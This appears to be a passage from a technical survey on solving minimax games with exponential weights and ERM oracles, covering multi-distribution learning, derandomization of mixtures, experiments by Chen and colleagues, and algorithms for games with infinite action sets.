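A more serious objection is that ERM is not available in practice either. Chen and colleagues, who use neural networks as an oracle, write that training one is a non-convex problem with no performance guarantee, and they assume that the trained network comes within a factor α of the best. Training is hard even for tiny models. Blum and Rivest proved in 1992 that it is NP-hard to find two half-spaces whose intersection fits a set of labelled points, and a network with two hidden units can represent such an intersection.

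ERM is still the better assumption, because it fails less often on real data and a user can sometimes check it. Since losses cannot be negative, a network that reaches an average loss of 0.02 on the weighted training sample has an oracle error of at most 0.02 on that sample.

This certificate is least useful for the largest networks. A network that fits all n training sets perfectly earns the same payoff on each, so the finite player's weights stop changing and the game on the sample ends. The network may still do much worse on new patients at one hospital than at another. The bound κ does not help, because it is trivial for a class that can fit any labels. For such networks, the finite player should compute its payoffs from held-out examples.

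Even an exact ERM oracle may not solve the problem the algorithm needs solved. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) studies predictors that must do nearly as well on every subgroup of a population as the best model for that subgroup. The groups may overlap and be too numerous to list, so the paper's oracle searches over pairs of a group and a model. Okoroafor shows that this joint oracle cannot, in general, be built efficiently from one ERM oracle for groups and another for models. From any graph, one can construct two classes that each have fast ERM, but for which a single joint query gives the size of the graph's maximum cut, which is NP-hard to compute. The obvious heuristic is to alternate between the two separate oracles, but this finds only a local optimum.

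With the joint oracle, Okoroafor's algorithm needs about (d + d′)/ε² examples, where d and d′ are the VC dimensions of the two classes. No learner can use fewer in general, even with unlimited computation. The number of oracle calls grows as (d + d′)²/ε⁴, which is four million for two classes of dimension 10 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. If every person belongs to at most eight groups and a program can list that person's groups, 160 calls to ordinary ERM over the models are enough.

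Relying on ERM can also require more data. According to Okoroafor, this happens with multicalibration, where predicted probabilities must be correct on average within every group and at every predicted value. For a range of dimensions, learners that make a reasonable number of ERM calls need 1/ε times as many examples as learners with unlimited computing power. However, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that the oracle may be slightly inexact, since its algorithms work with any reply whose weighted sum over the examples is within 1 of the maximum.

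### Experiments with neural networks

In 2017, Chen and colleagues tested the scheme on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. The finite player weighted four versions of the images, for example the originals and versions with a grey, gradient or checkerboard background. In each round, the oracle trained a new network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units for 500 steps on 100 images each. After 50 rounds, they measured the average loss of the 50 networks on the worst of the four versions.

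The oracle has two versions. The first corrupts each training image once, with a corruption type drawn at random from μ. The second applies all four corruptions to every image and weights the four losses by μ. The table gives mean results over ten runs on four sets of corruptions.

| Loss on the worst version | Background | Shrinking | Pixel noise | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on one version, best choice | 8.85 | 7.19 | 1.82 | 8.75 |
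| Training on a different version each round | 28.35 | 11.54 | 1.93 | 9.92 |
| Equal mixture in every round | 2.06 | 1.74 | 1.30 | 1.46 |
| Exponential weights, random corruption | 1.38 | 1.48 | 1.29 | 1.36 |
| Exponential weights, weighted losses | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The equal mixture used the random-corruption oracle, so comparing it with the row below isolates the effect of the weights. The weights helped a lot with the backgrounds but hardly at all with the pixel noise.

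The oracle was weak. A network that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10% has a loss of ln 10, about 2.30, so the best losses in the table are roughly halfway between guessing and perfect prediction. Each network had trained for less than one pass through the 55,000 training images. Averaging the predictions of the 50 networks gave far lower losses, between 0.19 and 0.34. The regret bound does not strictly apply here either, because this loss has no upper limit.

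The learning rate in their theorem is 0.12 for this run, a quarter of the 0.47 that minimises the regret bound for payoffs in [0,1]. They also tried a rate of 0.56, which gave lower losses.

In their other experiment, Chen and colleagues used the greedy procedure for submodular functions as the oracle. The user picks a few people in a network to receive a message that spreads along the connections, and wants to reach many people in the worst of several possible networks. They made these networks by keeping each connection of a base graph with a small probability. One base graph recorded votes on Wikipedia and had 7,115 vertices, and the other was a complete graph on 100 vertices. The table shows the average number of people reached in the worst network after 200 rounds.

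| Method | Wikipedia, 10 starters | Wikipedia, 3 starters | Complete graph, 2 starters | Complete graph, 4 starters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy on each network separately, then a random choice | 56.6 | 35.8 | 19.8 | 11.3 |
| Greedy on the average of all networks | 82.3 | 46.6 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Greedy on randomly perturbed mixtures | 83.4 | 48.9 | 22.0 | 10.1 |
| Exponential weights | 94.3 | 66.4 | 36.3 | 17.9 |

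Exponential weights beat the best alternative by 13% to 65%. The gain was largest on the complete graph with two starters, where 50 networks were possible. Any fixed pair of starters is badly connected in some of these networks, as the result in 3.1 for the greedy choice on the average shows. A mixture of many pairs reaches a good number of people in each network at least some of the time.

Current work applies the same idea to language models, though with the oracle greatly simplified. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, trained models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems. They sorted the problems into groups by how often the model currently solved them and used exponential weights to emphasise groups with high losses. They report the share of problems on which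 at least one of eight attempts was correct:

| Model size | Standard training | Weighted groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7% | 55.7% |
| 4 billion | 56.3% | 63.7% |
| 8 billion | 62.0% | 67.6% |

In a smaller study on the MATH benchmark, accuracy on the worst group rose from 33.9% to 39.6%.

These gains are weak evidence about equilibria, because the procedure departs from the algorithm for both players. The model takes a few gradient steps between updates instead of retraining to a best response. The groups change as the model improves. The weights depend on a moving average that discounts old losses, while the regret bound requires the full sum of losses. Panaganti and colleagues state their guarantee for convex problems and offer it only as a guiding principle for neural networks.

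The loss used to set the problem weights is also a poor measure of difficulty. It is the training objective, which standardises rewards within each problem. For the model version that wrote the answers, the reward term therefore averages to zero on every problem, leaving only the penalty for drifting from the starting model. A separate method that did not change the problem weights, and only redistributed attempts among problems, improved the same score by about as much. The experiment is better evidence for uneven training effort in general than for solving a minimax game.

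### Testing a trained oracle

After training T models, a user can test the whole run by estimating its duality gap. One half of the gap requires one more search, for the most accurate model on data from the averaged mixture μ̄. The other half only requires running the mixture of models on fresh data from each of the n distributions.

Suppose the models' averaged accuracy is 0.80 on the worst distribution, and the finite player's recorded regret is 0.01. With an exact oracle, the gap would be at most 0.01. The user trains a new model on data from μ̄, using ten times as many steps, several random starting points and a different optimiser. Its accuracy on fresh data from μ̄ could come out in three ways.

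- If it is 0.86, the true gap is at least 0.06. The finite player's regret explains only 0.01 of this, so the oracle's average error was at least 0.05.
- If it is 0.81, the result is consistent with a good oracle, but a better model may exist that neither search can find.
- If it is 0.78, the test is worthless. The mixture has an accuracy of at least 0.80 on every distribution, so at least one of the T recorded models must reach 0.80 on μ̄, and the new search failed to match it.

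The user should therefore first evaluate all the recorded models on μ̄, which requires no training, and then start at least one of the new searches from the best of them.

The new search should use a different method as well as more effort. Two runs of the same optimiser on the same architecture are likely to miss the same models, just as repeated calls to the half-blind oracle in Game B all miss b = 1. The search must also stay within the class B. If a larger network outside B does better on μ̄, the oracle may have been exact over B and the class too small.

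Sampling noise limits how small an error the test can detect. With 10,000 fresh examples, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that the measured difference between two models' accuracies is within 0.027 of the true difference, with probability 95%, so a test of this size cannot be relied on to detect an oracle error of 0.01. The test also needs separate examples for choosing the best new model and for measuring it, because a model's accuracy tends to be overestimated on the examples used to choose it.

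Chen and colleagues checked all 4,950 possible pairs of starters on the complete graph with 100 vertices, so they could compare their results with the exact optimum. Averaged over ten runs, the best single pair that each run produced reached 73.3% as many people in the worst network as the best possible pair. The same enumeration gives the exact best response to any mixture of networks, so it can be used to measure the greedy procedure's error in every round. Enumeration is infeasible for ten starters on the Wikipedia graph.

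A user can measure the error of an oracle that trains neural networks by labeling the training examples with a randomly chosen network from the same class. The lowest possible error on those examples is then zero, so any error left after training is due to the oracle. The result applies only to those labels. Real data may be easier to fit, but it may also contain a rare pattern that training overlooks, so an oracle that passes this test can still have a large error in the game the user wants to solve.

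## Whether the mixture can be replaced by one action

After T rounds the infinite player has T recorded replies, and its guarantee applies to the uniform mixture of them. To play the mixture, the player picks one of the T replies uniformly at random each time it plays. The guarantee holds on average over these draws, and it fails if the finite player can predict them. In Game B, where the finite player's loss is b² for a₁ and (1 − b)² for a₂, an infinite player that alternates between 0 and 1 uses each half the time, but a finite player who notices the pattern can choose the action with zero loss every time.

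Playing the mixture takes no longer than playing a single reply, but the player has to store every distinct reply. In Game B, each reply takes two numbers and a count. The networks that Chen and colleagues trained on digit images have about 814,000 parameters each, so a mixture of 50 takes about 41 million numbers. When the replies are rules that turn data into an action, the mixture can sometimes be stored as one randomized rule. For example, a mixture of threshold rules for adopting a policy is equivalent to a single curve that gives the probability of adoption at each estimate.

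A hospital group may not want to draw a new diagnostic model for every patient. If it draws one model and keeps it, the guarantee only covers the average over the models it might have drawn. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) gives an example with n distributions, each producing a single input. The i-th model is wrong on the i-th input and right on all the others. The uniform mixture errs with probability 1/n on every distribution, but each model is always wrong on one of them. If a mixture's worst expected error is e, Markov's inequality implies that, with probability at least 1/2, a single draw has an error of at most 2ne on all n distributions. For e = 0.05 and n = 10, that bound is 1, which any model satisfies.

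### Three shortcuts in Game B

The infinite player has three obvious ways to get one action from a finished run: average the replies, compute a best reply to the finite player's optimal mixture, or keep the last reply. In Game B, the even mixture of 0 and 1 secures the game's value of 0.5.

| Infinite player's choice | Payoff against a₁ | Payoff against a₂ | Payoff secured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mixture of 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
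| Average of the replies, b = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Best reply to the even mixture of a₁ and a₂: b = 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The other best reply, b = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping the last reply fails in the same way as a best reply, however long the run, because the oracle returns 0 or 1 in every round.

Keeping the best of the T recorded replies is safer, because the program already has each reply's n payoffs and can compare what that reply secures with what the mixture secures. In Game B the best recorded reply still secures nothing. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on spreading a message through a network, the loss from replacing the mixture with one reply depended on the graph. On the Wikipedia graph, the best single set of ten starters reached 99.5% as many people in the worst network as the mixture did. For three starters the figure was 85.5%, and for four starters on the complete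 graph it was 50.9%.

### Why a best reply need not be an equilibrium strategy

Let μ* be an optimal mixture for the finite player. An optimal strategy ξ for the infinite player has to earn v against μ*, so it can put probability only on best replies to μ*. It also has to earn at least v against each of the n actions, which depends on how it weights those best replies. A single best reply is sure to meet only the first requirement. In Game B, for example, the finite player would switch from its even mixture to a₂ against b = 1.

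If the infinite player has an optimal strategy and μ* has only one best reply, that reply is optimal, because an optimal strategy mixes only best replies to μ*. In Game A, for example, u(a₁,b) = b, u(a₂,b) = 1 − b² and the optimal reply is b ≈ 0.618. But a computed mixture is only approximately optimal and, as the first section showed, its best reply can be much further from optimal. In Game A, if the mixture is a small e above the value, its probability on a₁ is off by about 0.6√e and its best reply by about 1.5√e. The best reply to a mixture 0.0001 above the value guarantees the infinite player 0.015 to 0.019 less than the value.

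Statisticians who follow a procedure associated with Chamberlain (2000) find an approximately least favourable prior for nature on a grid of parameter values, then report the Bayes rule for that prior. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues show that this rule may not be approximately minimax. In their treatment-choice run over 50,601 parameter points, the prior guarantees nature 1.451, which is within the tolerance of 0.15 of the minimax value of 1.5. The Bayes rule for this prior adopts the policy whenever the estimate is at least 0, and its worst-case risk is 1.74419, which exceeds the minimax value by 0.244.

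The failure occurs because the exact least favourable prior puts equal probability on two states, with effects of 3 and −3, in which the data have the same distribution. Every decision rule therefore has an average risk of 1.5 under this prior. This makes every rule a Bayes rule, including the one that adopts only if the estimate is at least 3, whose worst-case risk is about 4.25. Under the approximate prior, the rules no longer all have the same average risk, but the best response is still not a minimax rule.

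No other threshold would be better, because raising the cutoff above 0 increases the risk when the policy works, and lowering it increases the risk when the policy does harm. The statistician has to mix, and the equal mixture of the recorded Bayes rules is close to optimal.

Aradillas Fernández and colleagues also show that a single Bayes rule is ε-minimax if its worst-case risk is at most ε above its average risk under the prior. Here the limit is 1.451 + 0.15 = 1.601, and the rule's worst-case risk exceeds it.

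### When averaging works

Suppose that B is convex, so that any average of actions in B is also in B, and that each of the n payoffs u(aᵢ,b) is concave in b. Let b̄ be the average of the replies b₁, …, b_T. By Jensen's inequality, a concave function of an average is at least the average of the function, so for every i

u(aᵢ,b̄) ≥ (1/T) Σₜ u(aᵢ,bₜ) = u(aᵢ,ξ̄).

Taking the smallest of the n payoffs on both sides gives

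minᵢ u(aᵢ,b̄) ≥ minᵢ u(aᵢ,ξ̄).

The single action b̄ thus guarantees at least as much as the mixture ξ̄. The finite player's strategy μ̄ has not changed, so the duality gap of (μ̄,b̄) is at most that of (μ̄,ξ̄).

Game A meets both conditions. After 100 rounds the replies average 0.6139. Playing this number every time earns 0.6139 against a₁, the same as the mixture, because that payoff is linear. Against a₂ it earns about 0.0003 more than the mixture, and this difference is the variance of the replies. It therefore secures 0.6139, as the mixture does.

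One action can also replace the mixture in the estimation problem of Montiel Olea and Zubova, where the loss is squared error. For each observation, the statistician can average the estimates that the recorded rules would give. At every parameter value, this deterministic rule has risk no higher than that of a random draw from the recorded rules.

In many action sets, averaging two actions gives nothing useful. The midpoint between two sets of starters is not a set of starters, and averaging the weights of two neural networks can produce a network worse than either. But the networks' predictions can be averaged. Chen and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex in the prediction, as squared error and logistic loss are, a single predictor that averages the outputs of all T models has the same worst-case guarantee as the mixture. The loss need not be convex in the networks' weights.

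For their digit networks, this predictor is equivalent to a larger network with one extra layer, so it lies outside the class B that the oracle searched. It always gives the same answer for the same input, and in their experiments its loss was at most about a quarter of the mixture's. But each prediction requires running all 50 networks instead of one.

### A good single action can be hard to find

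Without concavity, the best single action may secure much less than the mixture, as in Game B. Finding that action can also be intractable even when best replies are easy to compute. Chen and colleagues prove this with a game in which the user picks k items from a list, and each of m loss functions adds up the losses of the chosen items.

The list contains one item for each set in an instance of set packing, the NP-hard problem of finding k non-overlapping sets in a given collection of sets over m elements. Each of these items adds a loss of 2/m to the loss function of every element in its set, and 1/(km) to every other loss function. The list also contains k decoys for each loss function, each of which adds 1/k to that loss function and nothing to the others.

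The user can easily find a best reply to any mixture of loss functions by taking the k decoys that belong to the least likely one, for an expected loss of at most 1/m. Mixing evenly over these m groups of decoys gives an expected loss of 1/m on every loss function, which is the value of the game. But any single group has a loss of 1 on its own function.

If k disjoint sets exist, the corresponding items have a loss below 3/m on every function. If not, any choice of k items contains either a decoy or two overlapping sets, so it has a loss of at least 4/m on some function. An algorithm that always found a single choice within 1/m of the best one could therefore solve set packing. The printed theorem allows a larger error, k/m, but the proof covers only 1/m.

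A user who can accept a larger set can also take the union of all the recorded sets, which does at least as well as each of them if adding items never lowers the reward. Chen and colleagues use this to get a deterministic guarantee close to the greedy procedure's 63% of the best worst-case reward. But with 50 objectives, a best worst-case reward of 0.5 and a further loss of 20 percentage points, their bound allows a union 783 times as large as the original sets.

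### One classifier for several distributions

Averaging predictions does not show that one classifier can replace the mixture when classifiers are judged by accuracy, because each answer is either right or wrong. The usual substitute is a majority vote, which is deterministic, and sometimes no deterministic classifier does as well as the mixture. For example, suppose there are three patient profiles and six hospitals, and each pair of profiles occurs at two hospitals, one where both patients are ill and one where both are healthy. A classifier that flips a fair coin for every patient has an error of 1/2 at all six hospitals. A deterministic classifier must give at least two of the three profiles the same answer, so it is wrong about every patient at one of the hospitals.

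Larsen and colleagues therefore ask only for a deterministic classifier that is nearly as good as the best single model in the class. Their hardness proof uses the same kind of conflict, starting from an N-by-N table of zeros and ones. Each column becomes an input, and each row becomes two distributions over the inputs marked 1 in that row, one with only positive labels and one with only negative labels. A deterministic classifier has an error of 1/2 on all 2N distributions exactly when it labels half of the marked inputs in every row positive and half negative.

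Charikar, Newman and Nikolov proved in 2011 that it is NP-hard to distinguish tables with such an even split from tables where every split leaves some row unbalanced by at least a constant times √N. In the unbalanced case, every deterministic classifier has error at least 1/2 plus a constant times 1/√N. A fast learner with a small enough ε would therefore distinguish the two cases.

By the theorem, either training or using the classifier takes more than polynomial time in the smallest of the VC dimension d, the number of distributions and 1/ε, unless randomised algorithms can solve NP-hard problems efficiently. This holds even if ERM is fast and the learner knows all the distributions exactly. The theorem requires that it be easy to find a set of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way, as it is for linear classifiers, for example.

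The proof relies on distributions that give the same input different label probabilities. When these probabilities are the same in every distribution, Larsen and colleagues can turn any randomised learner into a deterministic one, at least if the set of possible inputs is finite.

1. Run the randomised learner to get a mixture of models.
2. Draw about 1/ε² further examples from each distribution. Wherever the labels of an input clearly lean one way, fix the majority label as the answer.
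3. For every other input, draw one model from the mixture, independently of the other inputs, and fix that model's answer.

The inputs left for step 3 are either rare or have labels close to a coin flip, so no single answer matters much. By Hoeffding's inequality, the errors of the independent draws nearly cancel on every distribution. In the earlier example with one input per distribution, step 2 finds the right label for every input that occurs.

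For 100 distributions and ε = 0.05, the extra data comes to about 40,000 examples, compared with about 440,000 for the randomised learner of Zhang and colleagues, ignoring constants and logarithms. A table of the fixed answers could be enormous, so Larsen and colleagues compute each input's draw from a short random hash function. Using the classifier still requires evaluating every model in the mixture.

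For distributions that may disagree, they leave open whether a deterministic learner with unlimited computing time could learn from as little data as a randomised one. Its classifier would have to come from outside the class, as the previous section noted.

### Fixing the draws in advance

Step 3 is a practical version of a much older idea. *Elimination of Randomization in Certain Statistical Decision Procedures and Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* (Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz, 1951) proves that every randomised decision rule has a deterministic rule with exactly the same risks if there are finitely many possible distributions of the data and finitely many decisions, and no single observation has positive probability. *On Dvoretzky–Wald–Wolfowitz theorem on nonrandomized statistical decisions* (Feinberg and Piunovskiy, 2005) extends the result to very general decision sets and loss functions.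 The 1951 paper also gives counterexamples showing that the result can fail with infinitely many distributions.

The data can supply the randomness. Suppose a policy maker's rule adopts the policy with probability 0.3 when the estimate is near −1.2. The policy maker could instead adopt it whenever the fifth and sixth decimals of the estimate form a number below 30. Those digits are practically uniform whatever the true effect is, so the risk hardly changes.

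This trick fails when the same observation keeps recurring. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, give an example using calibration, which requires an event to occur with frequency p among the cases where the predictor answers p. Two inputs are equally common, and the event never occurs for x₁ and always occurs for x₂. A randomized predictor answers 1/3 for x₁ with probability 2/3, and otherwise answers 2/3. For x₂ these probabilities are reversed. This predictor is calibrated, since x₂ makes up a third of the cases in which it answers 1/3 and two thirds of those in which it answers 2/3. But any deterministic predictor restricted to these two answers has calibration error at least 1/6. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* points out that a deterministic predictor has no error if it can instead answer 0 for x₁ and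 1 for x₂.

Inputs of intermediate frequency are the hardest. Up to constants and logarithms, a learner aiming for an error of 0.1 can fix random answers for inputs with probability below 0.001 and estimate the right answer directly for inputs with probability above 0.1. To handle the inputs in between, Noarov and Roth compute a confidence interval for how often the event occurs with each input, which is narrower for inputs that appear more often in the sample. They train a randomised predictor that may only answer near that interval, so its answers vary less for more common inputs. They then sort a sample to split the inputs that have not yet occurred into small cells, and use one random draw per cell.

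The resulting deterministic predictor is multicalibrated, which means calibrated within every group. Learning it takes about 1/ε³ examples, and no randomised learner can do better. Earlier deterministic methods needed about 1/ε⁶, so for ε = 0.1 the number falls from a million to a thousand, before constants and logarithms. The hardness result of Larsen and colleagues does not apply, because all the groups belong to one joint distribution and an input has the same label distribution in every group that contains it.

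Okoroafor adapted the method to learning a predictor that competes with the best model in every group. If the inputs have a computable order, the deterministic predictor needs no more oracle calls than the randomised one and, up to logarithms, no more examples. But it is much slower to use: if the classes of groups and models both have dimension 10 and ε = 0.1, the randomised predictor evaluates about 2,000 stored pairs of a group and a model per prediction, and the deterministic one evaluates about four million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

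*Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (2026) gives a general version that splits the inputs into pieces of small probability and fixes one random draw from the mixture on each piece. For any fixed bounded test, the resulting deterministic predictor behaves almost like the randomised one with high probability.

A deterministic output sometimes requires more data. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (2026) studies predictors that must be calibrated overall and whose errors must be uncorrelated with every function in a given family. It determines how many examples are necessary with and without randomisation, and deterministic predictors need more than randomised ones. The difference disappears when the logarithm of the family's size is about 1/ε.

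### Keeping fewer replies

If the mixture has to stay, the player can often shrink it by drawing k of the T replies at random and using the uniform mixture of those. For payoffs in [0,1], Hoeffding's inequality shows that the smaller mixture secures at most κ less than the full one, with probability at least 1 − q, if

k ≥ ln(n/q)/(2κ²).

This number doesn't depend on T, so resampling shortens the list when the run was much longer than ln n/(2κ²) rounds. If the run had only ln n/(2ε²) rounds, resampling with κ = ε would give a longer list than the original.

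Runs are long when the finite player uses noisy payoffs or a small learning rate. For ten distributions and ε = 0.1, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues prescribes 10.6 million rounds. Its payoffs lie between −1 and 1, so the required sample is four times larger than for payoffs between 0 and 1. A random sample of 1,060 models from the run then loses at most another 0.1 with probability 95%. The player can check any sample by averaging the recorded payoffs, and draw again if the result is poor.

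When n is small, the linear program over the recorded replies does better than random selection because it keeps at most n of them. For the digit networks, it would keep at most four of the 50. It selects them for their low measured losses, so their guarantee needs to be checked on fresh images.

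## When both players have infinitely many actions

The method needs one player's list of actions to be finite, both to guarantee that the game has a value and to give exponential weights a fixed set of actions. When both lists are infinite, a program has to build finite lists for both players as it runs. In some games this can't succeed, because there is no equilibrium to approximate.

In this section, the minimiser chooses actions from a set A to make the payoff u small, and the maximiser chooses actions from a set B to make it large.

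### The integer game

Suppose the minimiser names a whole number a, the maximiser names a whole number b, and the payoff is 1 if b ≥ a and 0 otherwise. This is the earlier game in which the larger number wins, with ties going to the maximiser. It has no value, because once either player announces a mixture, the other can win with probability arbitrarily close to 1 by naming a large enough number.

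Cutting both lists off at some large N gives the game a value, but the value is meaningless because it depends only on who wins ties. The maximiser can guarantee a win by naming N, so the value is 1. If ties went to the minimiser instead, the value would be 0, however large N is.

Exponential weights also breaks down here in an instructive way. The usual start gives every action the same weight, which is impossible on an infinite list, but unequal starting probabilities are possible, for example pₖ = 1/(k(k + 1)) for the number k. The proof of the regret bound then gives

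regret against k ≤ ln(1/pₖ)/(ηT) + η/8.

With η = 1, T = 100 and an oracle with δ = 0.01, every reply earns at least 0.99, because the supremum of the maximiser's payoff is always 1. A number k larger than all the replies would have lost nothing, so the regret against it is at least 0.99, and the bound then requires ln(1/pₖ) to be at least 86.5. The largest reply is therefore at least about 6 × 10¹⁸. The bound still holds, but it never becomes small, because ln(1/pₖ) for the best action in hindsight grows at least in proportion to T. With n actions and uniform starting weights, ln(1/pₖ) stays at ln n however large T is.

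Many infinite games have a value. Irving Glicksberg proved in 1952 that an equilibrium exists whenever the payoff is continuous and both action sets are compact, which for sets of real vectors means closed and bounded.

### Letting both lists grow

The algorithm of Assos and colleagues for two infinite players repeatedly solves games in which only one player is infinite. Val(A′,B′) denotes the value of the game restricted to finite lists A′ and B′.

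1. Pick one arbitrary action for each player. These are the lists A₀ and B₀.
2. In round t, the minimiser moves first. Solve the game in which the maximiser may use only Bₜ₋₁ and the minimiser may use all of A. The maximiser runs exponential weights over its list, with a plus sign in the exponent because it wants high payoffs, and the minimiser's oracle supplies the replies. Adding those replies to Aₜ₋₁ gives Aₜ.
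3. The maximiser moves next. Solve the game in which the minimiser may use only Aₜ and the maximiser may use all of B. Adding the oracle's replies to Bₜ₋₁ gives Bₜ.
4. If Val(Aₜ,Bₜ) is at most ε above Val(Aₜ,Bₜ₋₁), stop. Return the minimiser's mixture μ from step 3 and the maximiser's mixture ξ from step 2. Otherwise go on to round t + 1.

Each returned mixture comes from a game in which the opponent could use its whole action set, so its guarantee holds against every action. Suppose steps 2 and 3 produce pairs with duality gaps of at most ε. In step 3 the oracle's replies all lie in Bₜ, so they cannot secure more than Val(Aₜ,Bₜ), and μ limits the maximiser to at most Val(Aₜ,Bₜ) + ε. In the same way, ξ secures at least Val(Aₜ,Bₜ₋₁) − ε. Subtracting,

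gap(μ,ξ) ≤ Val(Aₜ,Bₜ) − Val(Aₜ,Bₜ₋₁) + 2ε,

which is at most 3ε when the algorithm stops.

The printed algorithm also stops if the minimiser's turn lowers the value by at most ε, and this test can stop it too early in the first round. Suppose the maximiser's starting action always gives a payoff of 0 and some other action always gives 1. The minimiser cannot lower a payoff of 0, so the algorithm stops and returns the starting action for the maximiser, with a duality gap of 1. The proof that the output is a 5ε-Nash equilibrium does not cover this case because it assumes that the maximiser has already had a turn. Dropping the test repairs the algorithm, and the bound below on the number of rounds holds without it.

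In the integer game, suppose both players start with only the number 1. The minimiser adds a larger number, which lowers the value from 1 to 0. The maximiser then adds a number at least as large, which raises the value back to 1. This repeats forever, so the algorithm never stops.

### Why the lists stay short

Solving a game against a list of k actions takes about ln k/(2ε²) oracle calls, and each call adds at most one action. A turn therefore adds at most about ln k/(2ε²) actions, which grows only logarithmically with k. For ε = 0.1 and exact oracles, the limits are as follows.

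| After round | Minimiser's list at most | Maximiser's list at most | Oracle calls at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | 182 | 297 | 477 |
| 3 | 467 | 605 | 1,070 |
| 10 | 3,030 | 3,215 | 6,243 |

After t rounds, the lengths of the lists and the number of calls are at most of order (t/ε²) ln(t/ε²). The amount of computation therefore depends almost entirely on how many rounds the algorithm takes to stop.

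### Triangular tables

The integer game shows what can keep the algorithm going. Its payoffs for the numbers 1 to 4 form a triangle:

| | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a = 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a = 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a = 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ε-fat-threshold dimension of a game is the size of the largest table of this kind in it, meaning the largest m for which there are actions a₁, …, aₘ and b₁, …, bₘ and a number θ such that u(aᵢ,bⱼ) is at least θ + ε whenever i ≤ j and at most θ whenever i > j. In the integer game it is infinite, because the game contains such tables of every size.

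Smooth games have small triangles. Suppose A is the interval [0,1] and the payoff changes by at most 2 per unit of a. For any two rows i < k of a triangle, the payoffs in column i differ by at least ε, so aᵢ and aₖ are at least ε/2 apart. For ε = 0.1, a triangle therefore has at most 21 rows.

A similar triangle appears whenever the algorithm runs for a long time. Suppose it has run for T rounds without stopping. In each round, the value is xₜ = Val(Aₜ,Bₜ₋₁) after the minimiser's turn, and the maximiser's turn then raises it by more than ε. Divide [0,1] into intervals of width ε/2. One interval contains at least εT/2 of the numbers xₜ. Let θ be its upper end, and keep only the rounds whose xₜ lies in this interval. In these rounds, xₜ is at most θ, and the value after the maximiser's turn is above θ + ε/2.

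For each of these rounds, let αₜ be the minimiser's optimal mixture in the game (Aₜ,Bₜ₋₁) and βₜ the maximiser's optimal mixture in (Aₜ,Bₜ). Because the lists only grow, two inequalities hold.

- If j is a later round than k, the maximiser already had all the actions in βₖ when αⱼ was optimal, so u(αⱼ,βₖ) ≤ θ.
- If j is the same round as k or an earlier one, the minimiser had all the actions in αⱼ when βₖ was optimal, so u(αⱼ,βₖ) > θ + ε/2.

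These mixtures form a triangle with at least εT/2 rows. The algorithm therefore stops after at most about 2d/ε rounds, where d is the ε/2-fat-threshold dimension of the game in which mixtures count as actions. For d = 20 and ε = 0.1, that is about 400 rounds.

A finite dimension is sufficient but not necessary for a game to have a value. Suppose the minimiser names a and the maximiser names b, both in [0,1], and the payoff is again 1 if b ≥ a. This game contains triangles of every size, yet its value is 1, since the maximiser can always name 1. Whether the algorithm stops depends on the oracles. If the minimiser's oracle always returns the number halfway between the maximiser's largest number and 1, and the maximiser's oracle always returns that same number, the algorithm never stops.

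### From single actions to mixtures

The bound uses triangles of mixtures, which can be far larger than any triangle of single actions. Assos and colleagues relate the two kinds of triangle with Ramsey's theorem, using an idea from Hanneke, Livni and Moran (2021). They first replace every mixture in a large triangle with an even mixture of c sampled actions, which changes the payoffs only slightly. For each pair of rows i > j, they compare two c-by-c tables of payoffs between single actions, one for αᵢ against βⱼ and one for αⱼ against βᵢ. The second table has a clearly higher average, so at some position its entry is clearly higher than the first table's. They colour the pair (i,j) by that position and the rough size of the payoff there.

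By Ramsey's theorem, if there are enough rows for the number of colours, some large group of them has the same colour for every pair. The single actions at that position then form a triangle. So if the game has no large triangle of single actions, the size of the triangle of mixtures is bounded, but the bound is exponential because the number of rows required is exponential.

In terms of the original game, the number of oracle calls is at most of the order of the smaller of

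exp(Cs/ε²) and (1/ε)^(C·I²·m/ε⁵).

Here m is the fat-threshold dimension for single actions, I measures how rich the payoff functions are, C is an unspecified constant, and s is the sequential fat-shattering dimension, a version of the Littlestone dimension for payoffs that are not just 0 or 1. The proof of the first bound uses sequential Rademacher complexity, a measure from online learning, instead of Ramsey's theorem. For s = 5, ε = 0.1 and C = 1, that bound is e⁵⁰⁰, or about 10²¹⁷ calls. The theorem is useful for showing that the algorithm stops, but it gives little information about how many calls that takes.

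### The square root of N

A result about finite games explains why the exponential cannot be removed entirely. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, studied games where each player has N actions and a best-response oracle that answers in unit time. Their algorithm finds an ε-Nash equilibrium in total time of order √N/ε², ignoring logarithms. They also proved that no algorithm can reliably get within 1/4 of the value in time much below √N. Without oracles, the best possible time is of order N.

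This is consistent with the count of ln n/(2ε²) calls for exponential weights, because that formula gives the number of rounds, and in each round the program also evaluates the payoffs of all n actions. Hazan and Koren's algorithm uses many more rounds but does very little computation in each.

| Ignoring constants and logarithms | Rounds | Work per round | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights over all N actions | 1/ε² | N | N/ε² |
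| Hazan and Koren | √N/ε² | 1 | √N/ε² |

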